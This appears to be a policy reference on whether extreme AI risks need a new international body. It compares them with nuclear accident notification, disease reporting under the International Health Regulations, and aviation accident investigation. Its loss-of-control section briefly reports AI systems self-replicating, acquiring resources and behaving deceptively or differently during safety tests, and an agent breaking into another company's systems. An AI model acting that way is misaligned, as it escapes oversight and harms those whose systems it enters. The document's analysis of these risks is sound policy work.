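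The public learned of the problem on 2 December, when three US agencies announced that the discoveries affected some systems in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the two companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for them.

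Two days before the warning, Anthropic published an unrelated theoretical attack on the same standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how severe the threat was while cryptocurrencies plunged.

What other governments knew depended on their ties to Washington. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC heard about the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Officials in the EU had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information, according to a Politico report relayed by Ayna.az's *Avropa yeni kibertəhlükəsizlik təhdidlərindən qorxur* (2026). Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, told Politico that he expected the important details to arrive late.

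A government outside the inner circle had little information to plan with. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their own systems to the newer methods in the first half of 2027, while the NCSC kept its deadline for the highest-priority British systems at the end of 2030. Without more information, nobody outside that circle can tell which date fits the danger.

There was good reason not to share everything with every country, because a method for breaking encryption is itself a weapon and a body with nearly 200 member states could not keep it secret for long. But a warning can leave out the method. Defenders learn nearly everything they need from "Replace these systems by this date", although attackers also learn that a weakness exists and roughly where to look. The American announcement was a warning of this kind, and other countries could have used a confidential version months earlier.

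VandeHei calls the secret cooperation between the companies and the government smart and proactive, and from an American point of view it may well have been. Other countries have more reason to worry, because an agency that breaks codes has a motive to keep a weakness secret for a while. There is no evidence that the NSA did so, and it issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected, but foreign governments have no way to check.

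The case clearly calls for cooperation, and probably for a standing channel for confirmed warnings that leave out the method. It does not show that the channel must be new. Washington would decide what to tell a new organisation much as it decides what to tell Brussels. There was no prior promise to notify other states, and governments could make one through their existing cyber agencies.

### Loss of human control over AI agents

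An AI agent outside anyone's control could spread beyond the country where it started. If it could copy itself onto rented computers in a dozen countries, no single government could shut it down. The Global Compact raises concerns about AI systems that replicate themselves, acquire resources autonomously and behave deceptively during safety tests, according to Founding Fuel.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems still lacked the capabilities for such scenarios but were improving in relevant areas. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so tests before release could miss dangerous abilities. Models have advanced a good deal since the report's evidence cutoff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it. That was a far smaller event than a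 lasting loss of control, but it means that part of the worry is no longer only theoretical.

Some researchers think this danger alone justifies a new organisation. Scholefield and colleagues review several such plans, including a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and a Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium. Only the international laboratory could develop models that need more than a set amount of computation to train. This is attractive because rival states would no longer have to race each other to build the most dangerous models.

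Other proposals would build on existing institutions. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes, with authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable. Stauffacher proposes that states negotiate a binding agreement in the UN's dialogue on AI and that the UN's scientific panel review the agreement's threshold.

The plans also disagree about which models to oversee. The lowest threshold in the review by Scholefield and colleagues is 10²¹ training operations. Stauffacher's is 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, up to a million times higher. A low threshold would cover many ordinary models, while a very high one would cover only a few developers. A high threshold suits the risk of losing control of AI better than the risk of weapons, since a small specialised model might be enough to help someone carry out a poisoning.

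Neither the institutes nor the UN panel could do the whole job today. Each institute answers to its own government, which may not want a foreign counterpart to order its leading company to pause. The tests are also immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. An order to pause would therefore often rest on disputed evidence.

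A more basic doubt is whether the catastrophe is likely at all. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that many scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. They break the path from a dangerous AI action to a permanent catastrophe into six steps:

1. The action has serious effects in the real world.
2. The effects spread widely.
3. Attempts to intervene fail.
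4. A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation follows.
5. Efforts to preserve or restore society fail.
6. The outcome becomes permanent.

Evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, but invented ones show why reasonable people disagree so widely. An expert who gives each step a 50% chance, once the previous one has happened, would give the whole path a 1.6% chance. An expert who gives each step 80% would give it 26%. An extreme risk, as defined here, does not have to be permanent if it causes mass casualties, so the first four steps are enough, and the chances of reaching the fourth are 6% and 41%. Someone can therefore doubt that AI will end humanity and still think that states should prepare.

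Of the six risks, loss of control presents the strongest case for a new body. Managing it requires cooperation, evidence about it arrives continuously, and rival states would want a neutral party to receive that evidence. No existing organisation has the mandate. These reasons support a small body to collect and assess reports, but not yet an international laboratory with a monopoly, which would require far more trust. States could start from the network of institutes, though giving it a treaty, a secretariat and the power to demand information would amount to creating a new body.

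### Military escalation involving AI

Suppose one state's software classifies a neighbour's military exercise as preparation for an attack and recommends putting missiles on alert. The neighbour's software detects the alert and recommends the same. Each side now has better evidence that the other is about to strike, and its leaders have only minutes to find the mistake. The Global Compact report, as quoted by Founding Fuel, similarly warns that AI systems supporting decisions on nuclear weapons "compress timelines and raise escalation risks".

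This mechanism is plausible, but it is not drawn from recorded cases. The most concrete event of 2026 concerns a different danger. During hostilities in June, attackers struck commercial data centres in the Gulf on the grounds that the centres supported one side's military operations. According to Stauffacher, the outages disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. The strikes show that a war over computing can harm bystanders, but they do not show that AI makes leaders more likely to start one.

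The Security Council is responsible for international peace and can impose sanctions or authorise force. But the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto such measures, as can Russia, Britain and France. The Council therefore cannot restrain the states whose military AI matters most.

A new organisation would have the same trouble, because no nuclear power is likely to open its command systems to foreign inspectors. States have reduced this kind of danger before without an organisation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea. Similar agreements could keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions and let governments ask each other at once about a suspicious signal. Preventing military escalation requires cooperation,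 but mostly between the rivals. Other countries would have little influence over such a deal, which is a drawback, though they can already raise the matter at the UN.

### Mass manipulation

Governments can run influence campaigns against voters abroad, and a single company's chatbot can advise people in a hundred countries. By the end of 2025, experiments had found that AI-generated content could change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content. Bengio and colleagues add that real cases of manipulation existed but were not yet widespread. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* cites a 118% rise in activity involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in 2024. That figure does not measure how many people the deepfakes deceived, let alone whether a society lost its ability to govern itself.

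Those who put manipulation on the list worry that it could make every other emergency worse, because a public that trusts nothing it reads may not follow instructions in an epidemic or accept the result of an election. The argument has some force, but it supports treating manipulation as a contributor to disasters more often than as a disaster in its own right.

No international body is responsible for dealing with manipulation by AI. The 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, sets out principles but does not bind states. Human rights treaties protect freedom of expression and would rightly obstruct an international censor. The deeper obstacle is that governments disagree about what counts as manipulation. Some would use a shared definition against their domestic critics, and some run influence campaigns of their own.

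Cooperation makes sense for the technical part, such as tracing where an image or recording came from, one of the areas Dennis and colleagues rated strong. Existing standards organisations can do that work without ruling on what is true, so the test gives no reason to create a new body here.

### Concentration of power through AI

Dependence on foreign technology is common and usually tolerable. It becomes an extreme risk if AI lets a few companies or governments dominate others permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a related outcome, permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive and may even prosper but can no longer influence the future of civilisation. This could happen gradually, as institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI. If power were concentrated instead, some humans would still be in charge, but the rest could lose their influence just as permanently.

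Much of the evidence concerns the small number of actors involved. Stauffacher points out that the few developers of frontier models are mostly in the United States, China and Europe, while 118 countries take part in none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. VandeHei reports that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several models under a review process that it keeps largely secret. Decisions in Washington thus affect which models other countries can use. The title of a Euronews opinion article, *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026), reflects the resulting anxiety. This evidence shows that few actors would hold the means of permanent domination, though it does not prove that such domination is near.

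Competition authorities can restrain powerful companies in their own markets, though a government may not want to weaken a national champion. The Security Council cannot restrain its own permanent members. The UN's AI dialogue lets smaller countries express their views but gives them no power over the companies.

A global body could make matters worse. The largest firms can most easily afford strict licensing, and they would also have the experts to help write the rules. An international laboratory with sole permission to build the strongest models would be an extraordinary concentration of power. Stauffacher warns that most countries will reject binding rules if the leaders seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". The paper therefore proposes a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. States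 that accept limits on AI would get help with computing power and open models. Stauffacher concedes that many developing countries think the nuclear promise was poorly kept.

The bargain also conflicts with weapons control. Open models reduce dependence on a few suppliers, but nobody can take back an open model that turns out to help attackers. Stauffacher would address this by applying the binding rules only to the most powerful systems, which works as long as less powerful ones are safe to share.

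The choice of host would also matter. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and governments may judge such a body by who leads it before they look at its mandate. The Global Compact report may offer an alternative. It argues that countries with large markets or public budgets have leverage even if they build no frontier models. A group of these countries could use ordinary contracts to insist on several suppliers or on guarantees against a sudden cut-off.

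Addressing the risk of concentrated power requires cooperation between states, but those whose consent matters most benefit from the present situation. A standing body might help countries pool computing power, but it could be regional. The test leaves open whether the world needs a new organisation to check the leading powers, since nobody has explained how it would stay independent of them.

### The six verdicts

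The verdicts in this table are this reference's own application of the test.

| Risk | Does it need cooperation? | Does that need a standing body? | Must the body be new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | No. The OPCW exists, and the Biological Weapons Convention needs more staff and a way to check compliance |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes, for warnings at any hour | No. National cyber agencies need a duty to warn states beyond their allies |
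| Loss of human control | Yes | Probably | Probably, with a narrow mandate to collect and assess reports |
| Military escalation | Yes, mainly between rivals | Mostly no; direct lines and agreed rules matter more | No |
| Mass manipulation | In part, for technical standards | Yes, for standards only | No. Standards organisations exist |
| Concentration of power | Yes, but the leading states gain from the status quo | Perhaps, to share access | Unclear. A new body could entrench the leaders |

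## How states warn each other of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

For two of the six risks, cyberattack and loss of control over AI, much depends on one government warning others in time. Binding rules already require states to give such warnings about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. In each field, states agreed to the current rules only after a government had kept quiet about a disaster.

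### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet authorities told no other country. On Monday morning a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, and staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. Then other Swedish stations found the same contamination, and the wind direction suggested a Soviet source. Soviet officials denied knowing of any accident, then announced one on television at nine that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion.

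The delay mattered because some simple protections, such as iodine tablets, only work early. The tablets keep radioactive iodine out of the thyroid gland if people take them shortly before exposure or within hours of it. Poland began handing them out on 29 April, relying on its own measurements and foreign broadcasts, and reached more than ten million children. A Soviet warning on the first day would have given Polish officials at least two more days to prepare.

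States adopted the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs at once. It now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

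A state has to give notice when an accident at a reactor, or in another listed nuclear activity, releases radioactive material or is likely to. The material must also have crossed a border, or be able to, in a way that could matter for safety in another state. The state then sends two sets of information:

1. "Forthwith", it tells the IAEA and every state that may be affected what kind of accident has happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where.
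2. "Promptly", it adds whatever it knows about the facility, the cause, the amount and make-up of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and its own protective measures. It updates this information as the emergency develops.

The IAEA passes the first notice on to all parties and gives them the details on request. Every state must keep a contact point available at all times.

These are mostly the facts a neighbouring state needs to predict where the radiation will go. The state can report an "assumed" cause without waiting for an investigation. But the convention sets no deadline in hours, and its list of activities leaves out nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers have promised to report weapons accidents voluntarily. Enforcement is also weak. One party can take another to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out of both when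 it joins, and nobody can fine a state for failing to report.

### How the nuclear severity scale works

The convention has no measure of how bad an accident is. In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced one, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Events at each level are roughly ten times as severe as those at the level below.

| Level | Name on the scale | Example |
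|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima Daiichi, Japan, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | A plant exceeds its permitted operating limits |
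| 0 | Deviation | An event with no safety significance |

Officials consider harm to people and the environment, the loss of radiation barriers inside the plant, and damage to the systems that prevent accidents. A near miss can therefore reach level 3 even if no radiation escapes, as happened at Vandellòs, where a fire disabled safety systems.

Each country rates its own nuclear events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, and early ratings can be far too low. Japan rated Fukushima at level 4 on 12 March 2011, then raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. The scale helps the public compare events, but a neighbouring country that waited for the final rating before responding would have lost a month. A severity scale for AI incidents would have the same limitation, since the first reports would often be incomplete.

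### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. They found almost nothing else that a damaged reactor would release, so specialists suspected a plant that processes spent fuel. Researchers who pooled more than 1,300 measurements concluded in 2019 that the source was probably in the southern Urals, where Russia has such a plant, Mayak. Russia's state nuclear company denied a release there. A Russian commission suggested that a satellite had burned up in the atmosphere, but the IAEA knew of no satellite that fitted that explanation. No state has accepted responsibility.

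The state responsible may not have broken the convention. The ruthenium was harmless by the time it reached the rest of Europe, so the state could argue that the release had no safety significance for its neighbours and that it therefore owed them no notice.

Foreign monitors could show that a release had happened and roughly where, but they could not make a government explain it, so operators of similar plants elsewhere never learned from an official account what had gone wrong. Detection from outside can make up for a missing alert much better than it can provide the evidence needed to learn from accidents.

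### SARS and the International Health Regulations

In November 2002, people in the Chinese province of Guangdong began to fall ill with a new kind of pneumonia, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). China reported it to the WHO on 11 February 2003, after the organisation had heard rumours of it. China had no duty to report it sooner, because the international rules of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS killed 774 of the 8,096 people known to have caught it, in 29 countries and territories.

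Governments rewrote those rules in 2005 as the present International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007 and apply to nearly every country. They cover any event that might become an international health emergency, including chemical and radiation accidents. National officials use a flowchart in Annex 2 to decide what to report. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current version, which works as follows:

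1. Is it a case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS? If so, the country must always notify the WHO.
2. Is it cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola or another disease on a second list, or any other event of possible international concern, even one with an unknown cause? If so, officials go on to four questions.
3. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?
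4. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. If not, officials wait and reassess when they know more.

The guidance makes it easy to answer yes. An event can count as serious before anyone has died, for instance if it could have a large impact or the country needs outside help. Even inquiries from foreign officials or journalists count as a sign that travel or trade restrictions may follow.

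Guinea's Ebola outbreak shows how the flowchart works. In March 2014, doctors in the south-east of the country reported a disease that was killing many of its victims, including health workers. Nobody knew the cause at first, so it counted as an unexplained event, which the four questions cover. A laboratory in France then identified Ebola, which is on the second list. The outbreak was serious because people were dying and health workers were infected, and unusual because Guinea had never recorded Ebola before. Those two yeses were enough to require notification, but the other two answers were also yes. The disease could spread easily because people in the area regularly crossed into Liberia and Sierra Leone, and it was likely to lead to travel restrictions. Guinea notified the WHO on 23 March.

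The 24-hour limit for reporting an event starts only once officials have assessed it. Countries are supposed to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a notice can arrive three days after the news reaches the capital and still be on time. The rules also do not count the time before a local clinic recognises the problem. In Guinea, recognition came about three months after the first known victim, a small boy, died in December 2013.

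The WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories or messages from doctors. It has to ask the country concerned to verify them, and the country has 24 hours to reply with what it knows. The WHO normally does not share an official notification with other states until it declares an emergency, confirms international spread or has another strong reason to share it. This gives a government some protection if it reports an event that turns out to be minor. The WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an international emergency after consulting the country and a committee of experts. The Director-General can declare one even if the country disagrees.

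### How the health system performed

| Outbreak | First known cases | WHO received an official report or public notice | WHO's main alarm | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | November 2002 | 11 February 2003 | Global alert, 12 March 2003 | 774 known deaths |
| Ebola in West Africa | December 2013 | 23 March 2014 | International emergency, 8 August 2014 | More than 11,300 known deaths |
| COVID-19 | December 2019 | 31 December 2019 | International emergency, 30 January 2020 | About 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, by a WHO estimate |

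During the Ebola outbreak, much of the delay came after the official warning. The WHO took four and a half months to declare an emergency, and by then countries had reported more than 1,700 cases. Emails later made public show that senior officials worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. A faster notice from Guinea would not have removed those worries.

With COVID-19, the WHO's office in China found a statement about unexplained pneumonia on a Wuhan health authority's website on 31 December 2019. The WHO asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January, two days after the request, although the regulations allow only one day. On 20 January China confirmed that the disease was spreading between people. The expert committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the Director-General declared an emergency a week later, when there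 were fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China. The warning was late, but many governments took even longer to respond and did little until March.

The same regulations had worked faster in 2009. The United States reported a new strain of influenza to the WHO on 18 April, and the WHO declared an emergency on 25 April. States must always report new kinds of human influenza, so American officials did not need to decide how serious the outbreak was before reporting it.

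### The 2024 amendments

After the pandemic, governments proposed more than 300 changes to the regulations. A compilation by WHO (2023) shows that Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand wanted the main reporting article to set a 48-hour limit for assessing an event. The limit was not added to that article.

The amendments that states adopted on 1 June 2024 are more modest. They create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and add clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause to the events that officials assess using the four questions. They also change "may" to "should" in the rule on the WHO sharing what it knows with other states when a country refuses its help with a grave risk.

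The 2024 amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Four countries that had rejected an earlier set of changes had another year. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, as New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reports. Italy also rejected them. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a statement from the American public health agency, attributes the withdrawal to the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and the political influence of its members.

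The amendments also created a committee of states to oversee how countries apply the rules, and it was due to hold its first meeting on 31 August 2026. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO*, quote draft terms under which it would work through "collaboration and peer-learning approaches". They object that the draft weakens the states' oversight. The draft doesn't suggest that the committee would impose serious consequences on a government that hides an outbreak.

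### Why warnings come late or not at all

The best protection against governments that don't report accidents or outbreaks has been detection by others. Swedish radiation detectors revealed the Chernobyl accident, and the WHO learned of SARS and COVID-19 from rumours or public web pages. The WHO now searches for such signs continuously. In an average month, according to slides from WHO (2023), it detects about 1,000 relevant signals, highlights 40 for its emergency programme and records 35 new events. A government has less to gain by hiding an outbreak if it knows the WHO may find it anyway.

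Fear of economic loss discourages governments from reporting outbreaks, and recent events justify that fear. After the 2009 influenza reports, several countries banned North American pork, although eating pork does not spread the virus. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The regulations tell states to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but nobody can make them comply.

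We can't easily tell how often this fear keeps a government silent. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, a study of the national offices that send the reports, only 5% of respondents said they had ever decided against notifying the WHO of a possible emergency. One reason they gave was "maybe fear of its impact". Officials who have hidden an outbreak are unlikely to say so in a questionnaire, and the decision may lie with a minister who wasn't surveyed.

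Neither system does much to counter that fear, because a state that stays silent risks little more than its reputation. Heavier penalties might backfire, as fines do with voluntary reports, and the WHO needs information and money from the same governments. Practical rewards, such as medical help or a promise not to close borders, would be worth more to a government facing an outbreak.

Vague criteria give a reluctant government an excuse not to report, though they also let the rules cover dangers that nobody foresaw. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) tested the Annex 2 questions on 175 past disease events. An investigator applied the questions using only what was known at the time, and three experts judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The questions flagged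 44 of the 46 events that had been, but also 80 of the 129 others.

Nearly two-thirds of those reports would have been false alarms. Edelstein and colleagues accept this as long as countries send few reports, since missing a dangerous outbreak is far worse. The investigator's answers matched the experts' later judgement only half the time on seriousness, 58% of the time on unusualness and 81% on spread. The exercise left out politics, so it measures how well an honest official could use the questions. An official looking for a reason not to report could exploit how vague they are.

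### What carries over to AI

A Swedish detector could find Soviet radiation without Soviet permission, and a foreign hospital can identify a virus in a traveller, but many AI incidents leave no trace outside the company that runs the system. In the grid example, anyone in the district could notice the blackout, but only the operator's logs showed the command that the engineer had cancelled a month earlier. Nobody could tell from power cuts in two countries that the same agent had caused both. And if an agent broke its limits inside a developer's own network, the developer's government might never hear of it.

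Some AI incidents are easier to detect. An agent that breaks into another company's computers leaves evidence there, and outside researchers can test an open model much as laboratories study a virus sample. But both routes give only partial information. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) borrow the always-notify list for AI, but point out that no trigger can work if nobody holds the data it requires. An AI alert system would therefore depend much more on companies' honesty, or on legal access to their records, than the nuclear and health systems do on the honesty of power plants and hospitals.

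It may also be unclear which state should give the warning. A company in one country may develop an agent that runs in a data centre in a second and causes harm in a third. Under the nuclear convention, the duty falls on the state with jurisdiction over the facility or activity, and here each of the three could expect another to report. The health regulations also require a country that finds evidence, such as an infected traveller or contaminated goods, of a danger abroad to tell the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. A similar rule for AI would give countries that only use foreign models a formal way to raise the alarm.

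States would certainly fear losing trade over AI incidents too. A warning about an AI agent would reduce its developer's sales, and some of the resulting restrictions would make sense, unlike the pork bans. The loss would be smaller if the alert advised a narrow step. For example, grid operators could remove the agent's power to disconnect substations and keep using it to plan repairs.

### The case for and against the nuclear analogy

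*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and the comparison goes well beyond accident warnings. Supporters of the comparison usually stress that both technologies have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power, and could cause global harm.

Belfield (2024) makes the more practical argument, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, that training a frontier model takes huge, expensive and visible data centres. By 2030 a single training run might need five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each sensitive good under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Regulators could therefore focus on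 a handful of firms. Belfield adds that the case would be much weaker if developers found ways to train powerful models with less computing power or across many scattered sites.

Critics reply that AI moves faster than nuclear technology, is mostly software, and comes mainly from private companies, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology at the start. Chips give off no radiation that detectors could find. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can also copy them at almost no cost, which is impossible with nuclear material. And governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Most of the works that Hatz found on an AI counterpart to the IAEA stress the limits of using the agency as a model, including its trouble enforcing its rules.

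Hatz still thinks the analogy is worth keeping, because even a loose comparison can show what is likely to fail. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. An AI treaty that froze one country's advantage would probably meet the same response. But this is only one history, and nobody can rerun it to see which decisions mattered.

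The strongest argument for the analogy, that inspectors may be able to count the chips in a data centre, doesn't help much with incident reporting, because a count would not tell them that an agent inside had escaped its limits last night. The early notification convention is a better precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it on the day it opened, during the Cold War, so rivals can agree to warn each other. But they signed after a disaster that nobody could hide any longer, and they promised notice of civilian accidents, not weapons, which would give away few military secrets. A government might find it harder to promise notice about a frontier model that its armed forces also use.

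## How aviation and medicine learn from accidents and near misses

The nuclear and health systems are mainly alert systems. The usual models for a system for learning from AI incidents come from aviation and medicine. Air accident investigators study one crash in great depth, while medicines regulators look for patterns in millions of short reports.

### Who investigates an air crash

The international rules for investigating aircraft accidents are in *Annex 13* to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, maintains them. The country where an aircraft crashes must investigate, whoever owned or built it, though it may delegate the investigation to another state or a regional body. If the crash happens over the open ocean, the country where the aircraft is registered is responsible for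 investigating.

A single plane crash can involve several countries. On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet tried to land in Grozny, in southern Russia, then crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people on board, 38 died.

| Country | Connection to the crash | Rights under Annex 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | The aircraft crashed there | Runs the investigation |
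| Azerbaijan | Home of the airline and of the aircraft's registration | Appoints a representative, with advisers from the airline |
| Brazil | Home of Embraer, which designed and built the aircraft | Appoints a representative, with advisers from Embraer |
| Russia, among others | Its citizens were among the dead | Sends an expert, who may visit the scene and receives the final report |

The representatives can examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence and join the discussions about causes. The manufacturer, which knows the aircraft best, can therefore help without being in charge. Kazakhstan sent the flight recorders to Brazil, where specialists extracted the data.

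Russia had citizens among the victims, but it also held some of the most important evidence, since its president acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. Annex 13 requires every state to give investigators relevant information when they ask for it, but Kazakhstan had no way to force Russia to comply.

### What the reports contain and why they avoid blame

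Investigators must send a preliminary report to the other states involved within 30 days of an accident to any but the smallest aircraft. It gives the facts established so far. Publication is recommended only for accidents that attract unusual public attention, and even then it is not required.

*ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, lists four parts of the final report: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The other states first see a draft and normally have 30 days to comment. If the investigators reject a state's comment, that state can have it appended to the report. The investigating state must publish the report within twelve months if possible, and otherwise must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

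The recommendations are not binding, but a state that receives one must reply within 90 days and say what it will do or why it will do nothing.

Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. A pilot who expects investigators to pass a statement to a prosecutor may refuse to talk, and the next crew may then repeat the mistake. ICAO therefore requires states to keep these investigations separate from legal proceedings and to withhold the names of the people involved. It also bars the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes, unless a national authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. These rules protect the evidence, but police can still investigate the same crash and courts can still punish people for it.

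### When a state does not publish

Many investigations do not produce the report that the rules require. According to IATA (2026), the trade association for the world's airlines, states had completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents between 2019 and 2023. IATA counted 203 accidents, so about 75 lacked a proper final report. The completion rate ranged from 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, to 19% in Africa.

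Poor countries often lack investigators, but that cannot fully explain why some accidents have no published final report. FlightGlobal lists the 2022 crash of a China Eastern Boeing 737, which killed 132 people, among these accidents, and China has many engineers. Oman Observer's *IATA calls for timely accident reports to boost aviation safety* reports that states usually blame a lack of resources, while IATA suspects that politics sometimes plays a part.

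ICAO can do little when states don't follow its standards. According to Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021), it is not a global regulator and cannot close a country's airspace or shut down a route. It does audit how well states carry out its standards, and anyone can look up a country's score in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*. ICAO reports that by the end of 2024 states had put 56% of the accident investigation requirements into effect, the lowest share of any area, against 68% across all areas.

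Other states can put more pressure on the country responsible for investigating. If it does not investigate, states with a right to take part can ask to run the investigation themselves, and they may go ahead if they get no reply within 30 days. This doesn't give them access to the wreckage. The European Union also bans airlines based in countries whose safety oversight it considers too weak, which costs those countries money.

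States can also take disputes about the convention to ICAO's 36-member Council. In May 2025 the Council found Russia responsible for the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine, in which 298 people died. The ruling came eleven years after the attack and three years after Australia and the Netherlands brought the case.

In March 2026 ICAO's Council responded to several investigations that states had abandoned or handed to other organisations after suspected attacks on aircraft. ICAO announced new guidance under which a state with a conflict of interest may, but need not, invite observers or let another country investigate. The changes do not apply until November 2028.

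### How the United States collects near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots about the near miss, but it had no way to tell TWA's pilots.

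The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to collect such reports. But the FAA also punishes pilots, so it asked the space agency NASA, which had no power over them, to run the system. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and takes reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to each one:

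1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without the name, to whoever is able to fix the problem.
3. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
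4. NASA sends the strip back to the reporter as proof of filing and deletes its own copy of the details.
5. The selected reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

In 2023, for example, NASA relayed a report to the FAA that two charts, one for pilots and one for controllers, showed aircraft circling in different directions while waiting near the same radio beacon. The FAA confirmed the error and arranged a correction. Two crews following different charts might have met head-on, but without an accident, investigators would have had no reason to examine the charts.

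Pilots who file reports get some protection from punishment. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. Filing therefore does not protect someone who causes a crash, so the protection applies mainly to near misses.

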